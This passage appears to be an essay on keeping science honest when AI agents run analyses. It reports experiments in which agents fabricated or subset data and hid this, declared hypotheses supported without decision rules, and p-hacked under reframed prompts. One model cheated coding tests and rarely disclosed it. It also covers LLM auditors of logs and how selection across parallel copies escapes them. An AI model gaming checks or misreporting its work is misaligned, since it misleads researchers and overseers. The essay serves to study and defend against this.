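The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate before the scores were swapped, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. A careful researcher would have suspected a bug if a method did badly in training and very well on the test. The swap is an extreme case, but picking the method with the highest score also tends to overstate accuracy when the scores are ordinary. Suppose five methods are all 80% accurate and make independent errors on 1,000 test cases. The highest-scoring method will on average score about 1.5 percentage points above its true accuracy.

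Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained its models on the test data, so a developer could fix the problem by hiding the test scores until the system has chosen. The system must then rely on development scores, and it can't switch to another candidate if its choice does badly on the test. When an agent needs some feedback from the held-back data, REUSE can limit that feedback to accept-or-reject decisions, but REUSE misses small improvements.

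### Choosing tests that are too easy

If every confirmed claim earns the same credit, a laboratory can avoid risk by testing obvious claims, just as an AI agent can. Suppose a test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. A claim that experts already consider 95% likely rises to only 99.7% after a positive result, while one they consider 30% likely rises to 87%.

The choice of dataset can make a test easier too. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory 20 datasets with meaningless names, at five levels of difficulty, and asked each system to choose four. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly when it had no other information, with 18% from the easiest level. When it could also see the best existing score on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets, 47% came from the easiest level. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list,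 whatever their difficulty, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

A journal or funder could have someone else set the test, or draw the datasets at random from a list. This takes reviewers' time, and a random draw may include datasets that have little to do with the claim. Rewarding predictable successes less would also discourage safe tests, but some safe tests are worth doing. If there were almost no reward for replicating well-known effects, few people would check whether those effects are real.

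### Relabelling a failed test

When a registered test fails, researchers can move it to the exploratory section, call the study a pilot, or base their conclusion on another analysis. Reviewers of a registered report should notice these changes, but under preregistration alone, often nobody checks.

It is even easier to avoid saying in advance what would count as failure. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) show this by separating an agent's choice of methods from the verdict it draws. They had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. They then repeated the experiment, telling the agents to try defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

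The instruction had little effect on Claude Code's estimates. The share of estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance. But the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. For Codex, that number rose only from 3 to 5.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans had an explicit rule, such as requiring at least four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. Only 8 of 20 did with the other prompt. Among the runs without a rule, 2 of 9 found support with the neutral prompt, compared with at least 10 of 12 with the other prompt.

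Omitted rules can't be the whole explanation. Since 18 of the 20 runs found support, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have found it. With the neutral prompt, no run with a rule found support. Some of the later rules were probably weaker, and the agent may have ignored others. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from 10. In one run, the test specified in the agent's plan was not significant, so the agent relied on a looser count of results instead. Codex changed its rules differently. Five of its plans, up from one, accepted the hypothesis if either of two measures of immigration had a significant negative effect, which can nearly double the chance of a false positive.

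People's conclusions don't always follow from their estimates either. Among the 73 human teams, the share of a team's results that were supportive explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

The remedy is to register the rule in a form that fixed code can apply, as CONFIRM does, and to publish the outcome of every registered test. The drawback is that if one of the six measures turns out to be faulty, the code will still count it, and the authors will have to argue for a different verdict in the exploratory section.

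A rule also needs an "inconclusive" option. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a language model summaries of statistical results with different instructions for interpreting them. In one condition, the study was too small to settle the question, and the model was told to search hard for positive signs. A second language model, acting as judge, found fault with all 30 responses. Most wrongly treated the result as good evidence that there was no effect. When the model was told to be brutally critical of a study with a genuine effect, 29 of 30 responses cast unwarranted doubt on it.

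### Logging selectively

A log like Dirnagl's shows how a project changed course, but only if it includes the failures. Even well-meaning researchers leave things out. The human teams in the immigration project ran about 1.8 times as many models as their plans implied, because they added robustness checks they hadn't documented. Most of these checks were probably innocent, but a reader who sees only the plan and the article can't tell whether they were.

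AI systems have omitted more serious changes from their papers. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test cases, so an honest method could hardly score above 80% or 70%. In 5 of 20 runs, the AI Scientist v2 used a subset of the data or data it had made up, and it reported 100% accuracy in three of them. Some of its papers didn't mention the change of data. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper, although its logs recorded saving time as a reason.

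To find out how much logs help, Luo and colleagues had a language model audit the two systems' projects for four kinds of fault: inappropriate choice of datasets, leaks of test data, misuse of metrics, and selective reporting. For each kind, they used 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. With the logs and code, it caught 67% of selective reporting cases, up from 32%, with about the same rate of false alarms.

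This is a strong argument for making authors submit logs, but it doesn't show that the audits are good enough to act on alone. The auditor with full access still wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If 100 papers in 1,000 had a fault, it would catch about 78 of them but also flag 270 sound papers, and people would have to check all 348. The researchers also planted some of the faults by hand, which may have made them easier to spot.

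Automatic logging stops an agent from leaving out its failures, but full records take time and money to store and check, and may expose private data. They also miss any searching someone does outside the logged environment.

### Selection without intent

Rules against misconduct mainly help when people know they are doing something wrong. Balani and Panda summarise an experiment by Asher and colleagues that shows how limited this protection can be. Two coding agents analysed four published political science datasets that contained little or no effect. They refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents systematically tried alternative analyses. Their results were most inflated where the study's design allowed the most choice of analysis.

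In the systems that Luo and colleagues tested, the problem arose even without a misleading prompt. Their developers may only have wanted the most promising study to go forward, and an instruction not to p-hack wouldn't have changed which scores the selection mechanism had access to.

Slanted opinions in a prompt seem to matter less than requests for a particular kind of result. Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the agents a prompt stating a belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. This changed some of the agents' methods but had no clear effect on their average estimates or verdicts. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible also made much less difference than telling the agent to look for support. A laboratory that removes biased language from its prompts but still asks for a "compelling" finding has therefore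 probably kept the larger source of bias.

Asking a model about its principles is no better as a check. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared models' choices in written dilemmas with their behaviour in coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because one test contradicted the task. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 dilemmas, but cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks and clearly explained the conflict in only 19 of those 103. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also rejected every shortcut in the dilemmas, and they never cheated in 240 coding tasks. These rates may not carry over from programming to statistics, but they are a good reason to test each model's behaviour directly.

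Most of the other experiments used models that have since been superseded. Luo and colleagues' main tests date from 2025, and Bertran and colleagues used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their exact percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But Gunsilius and colleagues found high false-positive rates in much newer models, which suggests that better models haven't solved the problem.

### Policing agents and people

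Agents are easier to police than people in some ways, because a laboratory can log every run, block access to held-out data and rerun the agent from scratch.

Auditing is harder when there are many papers to check. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes a single project's collection of 651 research papers that AI agents wrote without human guidance. Even if all of them were sound, an auditor with a 30% false-alarm rate would flag about 195.

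Parallel copies are an even harder problem. A user can run 100 copies of an agent on the same dataset, have each keep a complete and accurate log of its own work, and submit only the copy with the best result. An auditor who reads that log will find nothing wrong, because the selection took place between copies. The record therefore has to cover everything a user or laboratory ran, including abandoned projects. A company that provides an agent over the internet could report the number of runs, though this would reduce its customers' privacy. Nobody can supply that count for a model that people download and run on their own computers.
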